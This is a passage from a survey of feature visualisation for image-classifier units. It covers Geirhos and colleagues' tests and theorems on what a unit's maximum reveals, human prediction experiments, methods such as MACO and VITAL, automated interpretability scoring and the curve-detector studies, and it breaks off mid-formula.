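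### Other networks and newer methods

Geirhos and colleagues point out that other networks might give different results, but later work sometimes omits this qualification. *Probing the Probes* (2025), which studies ways of locating concepts inside networks, cites the result as a finding about convolutional networks in general, though the test covered only one network from 2014, one way of making images and ten class units. The test didn't include hidden units, which are what researchers most often use these images to understand.

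The group also asked anyone who proposes a new visualisation method to run the test. *Feature Accentuation* seems to be the only later work to do so, again on Inception V1, using Pearson correlation and 50 classes. Ordinary visualisations again scored poorly in most layers. The paper's own images scored above photographs when the penalty for departing from the starting photograph was moderate. Without the penalty, their activity became less like that of photographs and more like that of ordinary visualisations, so starting from a photograph is not enough on its own. A very strong penalty kept the match with photographs excellent in early layers but made it worse in later ones.

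The penalty makes high scores easier to reach. A search that returned its starting photograph unchanged would also pass, though it would explain nothing. VITAL would have a similar advantage because it matches activations directly.

Görgün and colleagues mapped the activity in the second-to-last layer of ResNet50 for five breeds of dog, though they did not report the test for VITAL. Photographs formed five separate clusters. Images made by the Fourier method gathered at one point, away from every photograph. DeepInversion's images fell into the right clusters even though a dog was hard to recognise in them, so very different images can produce similar activity late in a network.

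The Fourier images' isolation on the two-dimensional map suggests that ordinary visualisations may match photographs even less well in ResNet50 than in Inception V1, where similarity rises towards the end of the network. But such maps distort distances, and the results seem to depend heavily on the settings. Görgün's group found that Fourier images excited 90 hidden units of ResNet50 less, on average, than each unit's top 50 photographs did. Geirhos's group usually found much higher activations for synthetic images than for photographs in the same type of network.

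Fel and colleagues' plausibility score for MACO also compares the internal activity produced by synthetic images with that produced by photographs, and it covers newer networks. But it only ranks methods against each other, so it is still unknown whether the low similarity in early and middle layers occurs outside Inception V1.

### Forming hypotheses and confirming them

On their 2024 conference poster, Geirhos and colleagues describe feature visualisation as best for exploration and generating hypotheses, and advise against relying on it for confirmation. The synthetic dumbbells with arms attached, for example, suggest that the network uses arms to recognise dumbbells, which few people would have thought to check. A researcher could test this by removing the arms from real photographs of dumbbells and seeing whether the dumbbell score falls. If it doesn't, arms matter little to the score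 on photographs, even if they appear clearly in the synthetic image.

The group also recommends always looking at photographs from the dataset alongside the synthetic images. Photographs that strongly excite a unit pass the layer test because the network processes them as it does other photographs. They can still mislead because they may contain irrelevant content, such as the branch under a bird. Someone with access to a network can also alter it so that a unit's top photographs give the wrong impression.

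The advice to confirm hypotheses separately would hold even if the scores were high, because a high score doesn't settle what a unit detects. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a network trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass. If a unit responds only to the grass, a realistic synthetic image of a cow on grass would pass their test, but a viewer would probably conclude that the unit detects cows. An image of grass alone would explain the unit better but would probably score lower.

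## What the maximum of a function says about the rest of it

Geirhos and colleagues also object to activation maximisation on mathematical grounds. They prove that knowing a unit's maximum tells us little about its responses to other inputs, much as knowing the location and height of a country's tallest mountain tells us little about the altitude of its towns.

### Visualisation and understanding in symbols

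They treat the unit as a function f and scale its activation, and every colour value in the image, to lie between 0 and 1. They then model a visualisation as four pieces of information:

Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max)

Here x_max is the image that activates the unit most, and f_max is the unit's activation on that image. x_min is the image that activates it least, and f_min is the activation on that image. Assuming that all four are known gives us more information than the method often provides in practice, because a real search may stop at a local peak and people often look only at the maximising image.

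Understanding a unit, in this model, means predicting its activation on other images. D stands for any procedure that turns the four pieces of information into a prediction for every possible image x. It could be a formula or a person looking at the pictures. The error is the largest gap between prediction and activation on any image:

‖f − D(Φ(f))‖∞ = max over x of |f(x) − D(Φ(f))(x)|

Proposition 1 is about a procedure that needs no pictures. It predicts the midpoint between f_min and f_max for every image. Every activation lies between those two values, so the midpoint is never wrong by more than half the range:

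‖f − D(Φ(f))‖∞ ≤ (f_max − f_min) / 2

A useful visualisation ought to allow better predictions than that. According to Theorem 1, it can't guarantee them. For every procedure D and every unit f, there is a function f′ with exactly the same visualisation for which

‖f′ − D(Φ(f′))‖∞ ≥ (f_max − f_min) / 2

### Two functions with the same maximum

Suppose the input is a single number between 0 and 1. The "late" function creeps up from 0 to 0.01 as x goes from 0 to 0.99, then shoots up to 1. The "early" function shoots up to 0.99 by x = 0.01, then creeps up to 1:

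| x | 0 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Early | 0 | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.9999 | 1 |

Both functions have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1, so their visualisations are identical. Anyone who sees only the visualisations must make the same prediction for both functions. At x = 0.5 the functions are 0.99 apart, so any prediction is wrong by at least 0.495 for one of them. Sharper bends bring this minimum error as close to 0.5 as one likes.

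It would often be enough to know whether an activation is nearer the maximum or the minimum. Let m be the midpoint, and let 1[f > m] be 1 for images whose activation is above m and 0 for all others. Theorem 2 states that for every procedure and every unit whose output varies, some f′ with the same visualisation gives

‖1[f′ > m] − 1[D(Φ(f′)) > m]‖∞ = 1

The procedure puts at least one image in the wrong half of the range. In the example, x = 0.5 belongs in the lower half for the late function but the upper half for the early one.

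### From black boxes to constants

Knowing more about the function in advance might rule out some of the alternatives. The table shows what the visualisation can guarantee under different assumptions:

| What the user already knows about the unit | Predict its activation, exactly or to any chosen accuracy | Tell which half of the range it is in |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a black box) | No | No |
| It is part of a neural network | No | No |
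| The network fits its training data as well as possible | No | No |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit L (Lipschitz) | No | Only if L is small |
| It consists of straight pieces (piecewise affine) | No | No |
| It only rises or only falls (monotonic) | No | No |
| It curves only upwards (convex) | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant (affine) | No | No |
| It is affine with a single input | Yes | Yes |
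| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

Several rows hold because the late and early functions consist of straight pieces and always rise, and a large enough neural network can reproduce them exactly. The row about training is weaker than it sounds, because its proof relies on training data that Geirhos and colleagues invented so that each function would be the best fit. The inputs are spread evenly over all possibilities, and a weighted coin toss decides each label. The proof doesn't show that training on photographs could produce both functions.

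A limit L on a function's slope helps to determine its other values only if the limit is strict. If the function must climb from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and L is 1, it must be a straight line. If L is 1.2, its value at x = 0.5 lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Once L reaches 2, that value can be anything from 0 to 1. Ordinary image classifiers are very steep in some directions, since an invisible change to a photograph can reverse their decision.

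A convex function can't rise above the straight line between its minimum and its maximum. If the minimum is 0 at 0 and the maximum is 1 at 1, the function's value at 0.5 is between 0 and 0.5, so a guess of 0.25 is wrong by at most 0.25. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no procedure can guarantee an error below a quarter of the range for convex functions.

The "No" for affine functions is surprising, because the optimised image for a first-layer unit is a picture of its filter. Take two units that each see two pixels:

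- 0.99x₁ + 0.01(1 − x₂)
- 0.01x₁ + 0.99(1 − x₂)

Both units reach 1 when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, and both reach 0 in the opposite case. When both pixels are 1, the activations are 0.99 and 0.01. Each pixel goes to its limit even if its weight is small, so the picture shows the sign of each weight but not its size. If the search instead limits the overall magnitude of the image, as Erhan and colleagues did, the picture is proportional to the weights, and the maximising and minimising images and their activations determine the unit completely. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that such a constraint could make affine functions predictable.

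### Guarantees and trained networks

The theorems rule out any guarantee of correct predictions, but a person may still predict many units correctly. Geirhos and colleagues reply that anyone who guesses well for f must guess badly for some f′ with the same visualisation, and has no way of knowing which function they are looking at. This matters only if functions like f′ occur in trained networks. Geirhos and colleagues argue that their counterexamples are simple enough for a network to learn, but leave open how often networks learn them.

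A similar argument applies to learning in general. If any function were possible, a million labelled photographs would guarantee nothing about the label of the next one, yet image classifiers usually label new photographs correctly. So the theorems prove that inferring a unit's behaviour on other inputs from its maximum depends on an assumption about trained networks, which has to be tested by experiment.

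The measure of error is also strict, because a procedure fails if it is wrong on even one image in a billion. Geirhos and colleagues say that similar results hold for average error, but with constants that depend on the number of inputs, which is large for images. In the one-input example, at least, the failure is broad, since the late and early functions differ by 0.98 on average.

People can build networks that behave like the counterexamples. In one layer of ResNet-50, Geirhos and colleagues gave every unit an extra filter that stays at zero unless the activation exceeds anything photographs produce. Searches for a maximising image exceed that level, so they produced nearly the same picture for all 512 units. The network's accuracy on photographs did not change. The evidence for unaltered networks is indirect. For example, synthetic images and photographs produce activity with low similarity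 in Inception V1.

The theorems also suggest that simpler units should be easier to interpret. To test this, the group started searches from the top photographs for 84 units of Inception V1 and measured how sharply the gradient turned between steps. People predicted a unit's responses more accurately when its gradient turned less at the start of the search (the correlation between angle and accuracy was −0.36). The correlation was weaker over the whole search, and another measure of straightness gave a correlation of 0.02. The group calls this very preliminary evidence.

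### Adding pictures, photographs and weights

In practice, researchers have more than one maximum and one minimum to work with. The proof still applies when they add more optimised images, because two functions can share ten peaks and differ greatly close to them. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the same is true of top-activating photographs, so the theorems are no reason to prefer photographs to synthetic images.

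Examples with weaker activations are more useful. A single measurement at x = 0.5 distinguishes the late function from the early one. This still gives no general guarantee, because a function with no bound on its slope can take any value between the measured points. Sampling images at several activation levels, instead of only maximising, helps in the same way and has the same limitation.

Testing predictions on a random sample of photographs can show how accurate they are on average. Suppose someone studies a unit's pictures, predicts which half of the range the activation will be in for 1,000 random photographs, and is right 950 times. Their accuracy on further photographs from the same collection is then about 95%, give or take 1.4 percentage points, whatever the function looks like. This is consistent with the theorems, which concern the worst error on any possible image rather than average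 success on one collection. To show that the pictures helped, the score would have to beat that of always answering "lower half", which is usually right because most photographs excite a unit only weakly.

The proof does not apply to the weights, because they determine the unit's activation for every input. Nobody can understand millions of weights at once, but a researcher can use them to check a specific suspicion. For example, inspecting the weights of the altered ResNet-50 can reveal its extra filters.

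### How much moderate activations matter

The theorems reflect a practical worry that a maximum leaves out the moderate activations that make up most of a unit's ordinary activity. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, found that units' activations on ImageNet have a single peak and taper off smoothly, with no separate cluster of strong responses. Yet people who had studied synthetic images of a unit did little better than chance when tested on photographs from around the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very extremes.

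Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much the strongest responses matter to the network. They set each channel of ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded how the network's accuracy and error changed on each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. The table gives the share of a channel's total effect that comes from the photographs that excite it most:

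| Photographs included | First layer | Last group of layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 photographs) | 0.05% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Top 0.2% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

A photograph in the top 0.2% matters nearly eight times as much as an average one, but there are only 100 of them. But these figures probably exaggerate the role of moderate activations. Setting a channel to zero also removes the usual background level that later layers were trained with, which disturbs the processing of every photograph. Oikarinen and Weng also added up the absolute sizes of the changes, so small accidental ones accumulate instead of cancelling out. Setting each channel to its average instead of zero would be a fairer test.

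### Whether the meaning holds from weak to strong

Ignoring a neuron's moderate activations would do little harm if they meant the same thing as its strong ones. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) checked this for a unit in CLIP that responds to Donald Trump. They collected about 650 images from across the unit's range of activation, and someone who could not see the activations sorted them into categories. Above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% of the images were related to Trump. The unit responded more weakly to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence. As the activation falls, then, the unit responds to a broader but still related set of subjects. The paper explains that a chart of the categories at each level of activation can't show how many relevant images the unit misses, because the many images with activations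 near zero would hide them.

Oikarinen and Weng charted two units in ResNet-50 in a similar way. Unit 140 responds to birds throughout its activation range, with different kinds at different levels. Unit 136 responds to snowmobiles, skis and sleds at high activations and to dogs and similar animals at lower ones, so a picture of its maximum would leave out the animals. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) proposes giving each concept a range of activations around that concept's average, instead of one meaning for the whole unit.

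In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) divided the activations of 128 units in ResNet18 into five ranges and searched for the combination of labelled concepts that best matched each range. In 93% of the units, the lowest range matched only generic labels such as colours, which untrained networks also produce. Higher ranges usually matched more specific concepts. One unit responded to streets in increasingly specific settings, while another responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges.

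La Rosa and colleagues judged that only about 15% of the units had related meanings in all five activation ranges. They counted the other 85% as polysemantic, whereas Mu and Andreas, who had looked only at the highest activations, counted 31%. Comparing five sets of labels gives a unit more chances to look inconsistent, and La Rosa and colleagues warn that their judgement is subjective. Even so, the maximum seems to be a poor guide to the whole range for many units.

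Even for a perfect detector of one class, the photographs ranked below the top 0.1% by activation must show something else, because ImageNet's validation set has only 50 photographs of each class, or 0.1% of the total. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) reports that descriptions of units fit the top 0.1% of photographs well, but that the top 1% and 5% often show quite different things. If a husky detector also responds weakly to wolves, the picture that maximises its activation is misleading only if the network uses that weak response. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) describes an experiment that blocked one range of activations at a time, and concludes that networks use all the ranges, though the unspecialised ones matter less.

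Descriptions based on the strongest responses also predict the rest poorly. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) recommends judging a description by how well it correlates with a unit's activations on all inputs. By this measure, MILAN's descriptions of a late layer of ResNet-50 scored an average of 0.09 in Oikarinen and Weng's evaluation. Their own method, which fits a weighted combination of up to ten concepts to the whole range of activations, scored 0.38. Part of its advantage comes from using several concepts instead of one description, and even 0.38 leaves most of the variation in activation unexplained.

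## Whether the images help people predict a neuron

How well people can predict real units depends on which units training produces, so only experiments can measure it. Most of these experiments use a task called forward prediction, in which a person studies images that strongly excite a unit, then sees two new photographs and picks the one they think excites it more.

Guessing gives 50%, so raw scores look better than the knowledge behind them. If someone knows the answer on a share k of the trials and guesses on the rest, the expected score is k + (1 − k)/2. A score of 80% therefore corresponds to knowing the answer 60% of the time. People may also do better than chance without any help, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the usefulness of an explanation as a difference:

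utility = P(correct with the explanation) − P(correct without it)

Measuring the second term requires a control group that sees no explanation, which some studies lack.

### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested channels from most layers of Inception V1. They made synthetic images with the method from *Feature Visualization*. In the standard version of the task, participants saw nine images that excite a channel most and nine that excite it least, either all synthetic or all natural. They also saw two photographs from ImageNet's validation set, one that excites the channel strongly and one that excites it weakly. Participants chose the one they thought excited the channel more, rated their confidence and then learned the answer.

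In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and 92% with natural photographs. Without references, they were close to chance. The synthetic images helped a great deal, but people made fewer than half as many mistakes with photographs. They also gave their correct answers 3.7 seconds faster on average with photographs, and with more confidence.

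The second experiment, with 23 participants, varied the number of reference images:

| Reference images | Synthetic | Natural |
|---|---|---|
| One that excites the channel strongly | 65% | 73% |
| Nine strongest and nine weakest | 72% | 91% |
| Nine strongest and nine weakest (first experiment) | 82% | 92% |

Photographs scored higher than synthetic images every time, but the size of the gap is uncertain because synthetic images scored ten points lower in the second experiment than in the first, with the same arrangement. The result for a single image matters because publications often show only one image per unit. By the formula above, a score of 65% means knowing the answer on about 30% of trials.

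Borowski and colleagues had expected people familiar with convolutional networks to do better than lay participants, but found no significant difference. Because published pictures may come from unusually clear units, they also compared channels picked for their clarity with randomly chosen ones. Scores were slightly higher for the picked channels, but the difference was not significant. A study with ten participants could easily miss a small effect, though it would probably have detected a large one.

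Participants disagreed about how intuitive the synthetic images were, and a few called them exhausting. The researchers were often surprised that participants had found the right answer.

Participants chose between photographs from the extremes of each channel's activation, because the group wanted to measure the best performance people could reach. This makes the task easy, and it may also favour natural references, which come from the same extreme as the correct answer. Suppose a channel responds to birds, and most of its top photographs show birds on branches. Someone who wrongly thinks the channel detects branches will still usually choose correctly, because the correct photograph probably contains a branch too.

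Borowski and colleagues reply that these explanations are meant to show how units behave on natural inputs. That is a good reason to test people on photographs, but it doesn't show that people who did well with natural references understood what causes the activation.

Geirhos and colleagues suggest that synthetic images may be less helpful because the network processes them differently from photographs in most of its layers. However, they measured that difference for class units, while the participants predicted hidden channels.

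### Covering part of one photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a test in which people have to know which part of a photograph matters, because matching the overall scene doesn't help. They started with a photograph that strongly excites a channel of Inception V1 and made two copies, each with a plain square covering about a sixth of the image. They placed one square where it reduced the activation most and the other where the activation stayed highest. Participants had to choose the copy that excited the channel more.

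The study involved 323 people recruited online, and the analysis included 50 for each kind of reference image. Those who saw synthetic images were right 67% of the time. Those who saw photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch were right between 66% and 67% of the time. People who saw no reference images were right 60% of the time.

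The synthetic images therefore improved accuracy by only about 7 percentage points, compared with roughly 30 in the first experiment by Borowski's group. Simple rules that ignore the channel did nearly as well. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered gave 63%, and so did always choosing the copy whose square hides the plainer region. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the low scores.

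This is the most direct test of the claim that optimised images separate the causes of a unit's activation from what accompanies them. It gives no evidence that they do this better than photographs, but with margins of error of three to five points, it can't rule out a small advantage. The test is also crude, because a large square may hide several features at once. In some trials the two copies differed little in activation, and people tended to do better when the difference was larger.

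Photographs were no longer more helpful than synthetic images in this test. Part of their advantage in the earlier experiment may therefore have come from similarities between whole scenes, or the new task may have been so hard that it hid a real difference. The change of setting is not the reason, because photographs were again more helpful when the online participants repeated a version of the earlier task.

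### Newer and larger networks

Larger networks might be easier to understand because they have more units, so features can have separate units instead of sharing one. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues again used the task with two different photographs, this time on nine image classifiers. The smallest, Inception V1, has 6.8 million parameters, and the largest has 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. The researchers picked about 84 units at random from each network and collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks.

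No network's neurons were easier to predict than Inception V1's, and those in the newest designs were harder to predict. For every network, photographs helped people more than synthetic images did. With photographs as references, people scored around 80%, and their scores showed no clear relation to a network's accuracy on ImageNet. With synthetic references, people tended to do worse on more accurate networks.

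The decline with synthetic images may be partly due to how the researchers made them. Most of the method's settings had been developed for Inception V1, and the researchers adjusted only the most important ones for each network. An image from a newer network could be unhelpful because the search failed, even if the unit responds to something simple.

With synthetic images, people predicted neurons in an adversarially trained ResNet-50 significantly better than neurons in an ordinary one, which fits the clearer pictures that Engstrom and colleagues obtained from such networks. Even for the adversarially trained network, photographs helped far more than synthetic images.

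Synthetic images were of little use in the harder test, which used photographs from around the 99th percentile of activation, and scores with natural reference images also fell sharply. The units that people predicted best at the extremes were not reliably the ones they predicted best in the harder test. Success on the easy test is therefore weak evidence that someone understands a unit's ordinary behaviour.

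### Tests of MACO and VITAL

Fel and colleagues tested MACO, which fixes the strength of every wave in the image, using partly covered photographs like those in the 2021 study. In a pilot with 42 people, those who saw no visualisations were right 83% of the time. One of the two covering squares was often on the background, which made the answer obvious. For the main study, the researchers moved that square to another object or another part of the same object.

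The study recruited 191 people and analysed 174, excluding 17 who scored significantly below chance. This removes people who misunderstood the instructions, but it could also remove some whom the pictures consistently misled. Each participant saw one of three kinds of picture (MACO with its transparency mask, MACO without the mask, or the 2017 method) or no pictures. Everyone answered 57 questions about 19 class units in three networks: VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer.

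Fel and colleagues reported differences in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. MACO raised the log-odds by 0.92 without the mask and 0.69 with it, compared with no pictures. Both versions also did significantly better than the 2017 method, which did not differ significantly from no pictures. If people had scored 60% without pictures, these differences would mean scores of about 79% with unmasked MACO, 75% with masked MACO and 66% with the 2017 method.

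The 2017 method's pictures may still be useful. The reported differences imply that the method raised the log-odds by 0.26. If the standard error was 0.13, as it was for the other comparisons, the gain is about twice the error and is not significant after correction for several comparisons. A gain of this size would agree well with the small benefit in the 2021 study.

MACO's advantage is better established, but only for class units, which have familiar names such as "broccoli" and "computer mouse". A participant who recognises broccoli in the picture can choose the copy with more visible broccoli without knowing anything more about the network. Participants would have to learn much more from the picture of a hidden unit that responds to an unnamed texture. The vision transformer was the hardest of the three networks to predict.

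Görgün and colleagues ran two studies of VITAL, which matches an image's activations to those of real photographs. The first had 58 participants and three parts:

- In the first part, people saw a class name and rated from 1 to 5 how well a picture reflected it.
- In the second, they rated how well a picture for a hidden unit matched the photograph patches that excite the unit most.
- In the third, they described a picture in their own words, and a text model measured how close the description was to the class name.

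VITAL did best in all three parts, but participants never had to predict a unit's response. An ordinary photograph of a zebra would do well in the naming task despite containing no information about the network. The comparison with patches relates more directly to the unit, but VITAL builds its images from the activations of such patches, so the comparison favours it.

The second study did ask for predictions. It used covered photographs, with 42 participants and units from ResNet50:

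| Method | Four class units | Nine hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 Fourier method | 90% | 87% |
| MACO | 93% | 89% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | Not applicable |
| VITAL | 100% | 95% |

For the hidden units, these percentages fit 120 correct answers out of 126 for VITAL, 112 for MACO and 110 for the 2017 method. A lead of eight answers over MACO, on only nine units, is weak evidence that VITAL's images help more. The scores are much higher than the 67% in the 2021 study, so this version of the task was probably easier. Görgün and colleagues report no control group without pictures, and people in the MACO pilot reached 83% with no help, so we can't tell how much of the 95% is due to VITAL.

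### Replacing people with a similarity model

Testing every unit in Inception V1 with people would cost about $25,000, which is one reason researchers want to automate the judging. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) repeated the human experiments with several computed measures of image similarity in place of people.

In 2024 Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, developed this into the Machine Interpretability Score. Their program uses DreamSim, a model trained to judge the similarity of images as people do. Let E⁺ be the images that excite a unit most and E⁻ those that excite it least. Let q⁺ be the correct photograph in a trial and q⁻ the other one. If s(q, E) is the average similarity between a photograph and a set of images, the program computes

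d = [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)]

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−αd))

Here p is the estimated probability of a correct choice, and α controls how quickly p rises with d. Suppose the correct photograph has a similarity of 0.5 to the exciting images and 0.3 to the others, while the wrong one has similarities of 0.3 and 0.4 respectively. Then d is 0.2 − (−0.1) = 0.3, and if α is 6, p is about 86%. The unit's score is the average p over 20 trials.

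For units that people had already judged, the automatic and human scores correlated at 0.80. The highest possible value was about 0.82, because the human scores contain random error. The researchers also used the program to choose untested units, and 236 people tried to predict them. People did best on the units with the highest automatic scores and worst on those with the lowest.

The researchers then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, using photographs as references. Inception V1 scored highest, and more accurate networks tended to score lower. Units in wider layers generally scored higher, as one would expect if wider layers need less superposition. The researchers also made a first comparison between a layer's original units and features from two kinds of sparse autoencoder, and found no systematic difference. This result is relevant to the hope that autoencoder features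 have clearer meanings, but it provides little evidence about optimised images of those features.

A high score doesn't show that a unit does anything useful. A ResNet-50 with random weights scored above chance, apparently because many of its units respond to colour. During training, the average score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the data, then fell as the network became more accurate. The researchers suspect that simple detectors for colours and shapes appear first and more complex ones later replace them. If so, the network's units become harder to predict as they become more useful for classification.

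*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) scores a unit on how clear a common theme its example images have and whether those images contain several distinct meanings. The scoring doesn't use a prediction task. The paper compares the scores with people's judgements in user studies.

Zhou and colleagues also gave their picture-rating task to two language models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite. GPT-5.4 gave EnergyDPS, the group's own method, an average rating of 2.90 out of 4 and MACO 2.09, while Gemini-3-flash-lite gave them 3.09 and 2.57. Both models agreed with the human raters that EnergyDPS was clearest. But judges can agree on a clear theme that has little to do with the unit, just as Bolukbasi's annotators found patterns for random directions in BERT.

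Language model researchers already commonly judge explanations automatically. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes a method in which one model writes a description of a feature, and the description is scored by how well it helps predict when the feature is active. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) warns that regularities in the test data can inflate such scores. The MACO pilot had a similar problem, since people could often find the right answer without an explanation.

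### Helpful pictures and faithful pictures

Forward prediction measures whether a picture shows a visible feature that separates the photographs that activate a unit most from those that activate it least. It can therefore expose some unfaithful pictures, such as the misleading doughnut picture from the network that Geirhos and colleagues altered, which would not help anyone predict the unit's response to photographs. The 82% accuracy for ordinary channels in Inception V1 is good evidence that such complete mismatches are uncommon there, at least at the extremes of activation.

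People can use a picture to predict a unit's response correctly and still misunderstand what the unit responds to. Suppose a "zebra" unit responds only to stripes, and a method that relies on real photographs produces a complete zebra. A viewer will correctly predict that the unit responds more to a zebra than to a lorry, but may believe that the animal's shape matters. Asking the viewer to choose between two copies of a zebra photograph, one with the head covered and the other with the striped flank covered, would reveal the mistake. A useful control for class units would be to show some participants pictures made from the class name alone. If they predicted the unit as well as participants who saw the method's pictures, those pictures would have added little information beyond the name.

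Conversely, an accurate picture may be impossible to read. If a unit responds to fine patterns that people can't see, as the work of Ilyas and colleagues suggests some might, an accurate picture would contain those patterns and people would score near chance. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off in their class pictures between helping people and reflecting the network's exact reasoning. A low score therefore doesn't show whether the picture is wrong or people can't read it.

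Prediction is also only one possible use of the images. *Understanding AI from the Inside* proposes a separate measure, debugging utility, for how much an explanation raises the chance that someone will fix a model's error. None of the experiments with people described here measured this. A picture of a dumbbell with an arm attached might be no better than photographs for predicting which image the "dumbbell" unit prefers, but it could still help a researcher notice a flaw in the training data.

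## Findings from synthetic images that held on photographs

Researchers have sometimes formed a guess from synthetic images and then confirmed it on photographs or in the network's weights. These cases are the best argument that synthetic images are relevant to ordinary computation. In the most thorough one, *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) spent months studying ten curve detectors in layer mixed3b of Inception V1.

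### Curve detectors across the range of activation

The optimised pictures for these units always showed curves, even when Cammarata and colleagues added a diversity term to make the pictures differ. To find out whether the units respond weakly to anything else, the group studied one unit, number 379, over its whole range of activation.

The unit's value before ReLU shows how close the unit is to responding even when its output is zero. This value averaged about −200 and was positive in only 11% of cases. Clear curves produced the strongest responses, and flawed curves produced weaker ones. Values near zero mostly came from straight lines or images without arcs, and the most negative values came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the unit's preferred orientation.

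Cammarata then sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing their activations. The sample had a fixed number of images from each band of activation, so it contained far more strong responses than ordinary photographs produce. To correct for this, the group multiplied each activation by how often it occurs. For example, an activation of 50 that occurs in 4% of cases contributes 2 to the average, and an activation of 1,000 that occurs in 0.1% of cases contributes 1, so the rare strong response still adds substantially to the average. By this measure, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's activation.

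The group attributes the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that activated the unit by mistake. As evidence, it multiplied each earlier unit's activation by its weight to get that unit's contribution to the curve detector, then made a synthetic picture of the contributions. These pictures showed faint curves in many photographs that Cammarata had labelled as having none. However, many of the earlier units are themselves curve or line detectors, so the pictures might show curves regardless of what had activated those units. A second person's labels would have been more independent, especially because Cammarata began to see afterimages of curves after looking at hundreds of them.

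Many of the photographs that most strongly excite unit 379 show clocks, so if the group had looked only at photographs, they might have wrongly concluded that it detects clocks.

### Drawn curves, weights and a replacement

The group tested whether the ten units detect the same shape at different angles by rotating photographs that excited one of them. As that unit's response faded, that of the unit with the next orientation grew. The ten units left some gaps between orientations, and other units that respond to two orientations partly filled them. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* later used sparse autoencoders to find more curve detectors for these gaps. These detectors had not been apparent from individual neurons, so a catalogue with one picture per neuron would have missed them.

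The group also drew its own curves, which let it vary the angle and the radius separately. Some simple drawings raised a unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. The drawings that activated a unit most had about the same orientation and curvature as its optimised picture, and colour made little difference. Sharp angles activated the units less than curves did, and mainly when one of the angle's two lines followed the preferred curve. The response grew as the group rounded the angle into an arc. But some barely visible changes to a drawing shifted the activation by several standard deviations, so the units are less reliable than the word "detector" suggests.

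The weights show how the units work. Olah and colleagues examined the connections from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer, each a five-by-five grid of weights. If the earlier and later units prefer similar orientations, the positive weights form a curve, so the later unit adds up evidence for short pieces of curve at successive points along an arc. The weights along the arc are negative if the units prefer opposite orientations. The pattern of weights rotates with the preferred orientation. Many smaller weights remain unexplained.

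In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues used this explanation to build artificial curve detectors with hand-set weights. The artificial detectors responded to drawn curves of various radii and orientations approximately as the originals did. They handled colour and texture less well, so they reproduced the main calculation but not everything that training produced.

Most of this evidence doesn't depend on the optimised pictures:

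| Evidence | Would it stand without optimised pictures? |
|---|---|
| Hand-labelled photographs | Yes, though the group used the pictures to define the preferred angle |
| Rotated photographs and drawn curves | Yes |
| Weights | Mostly, if other tests show what the earlier units detect |
| Hand-set replacement | Yes, as a test of the explanation |
| Pictures of contributions within a photograph | No |
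| Repeated searches with a diversity term | No |

The optimised images mainly supplied an early hypothesis and some evidence that the units have no second, equally strong preference. The hypothesis also had other sources, because published figures had hinted at curve detectors since 2013 and the group looked at photographs alongside the optimised images.

A less obvious example than curves is a family of units described in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), which respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. Olah and colleagues did not understand these units at first. They now think the units help find the edges of objects, especially against blurred backgrounds, and that the tests used on curve detectors also work for these units.

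### A baseball in a photograph of a whale

Curve detectors behave on photographs much as their pictures suggest. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, used synthetic images to find something less expected, that unrelated objects can count as evidence for the same class. They built a map of the activity that photographs produce in a layer of Inception V1:

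1. Run a million training photographs through the network, and record the layer's activations at one random position in each.
2. Arrange the million lists of activations on a two-dimensional map, with similar lists close together.
3. Divide the map into a grid and average the lists in each cell.
4. Make a synthetic image for each average.
5. Estimate how much each average raises or lowers the score for every class, by multiplying activations by gradients.

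If v is a cell's average and h is the activity that the synthetic image produces at one position, the search in step 4 maximises

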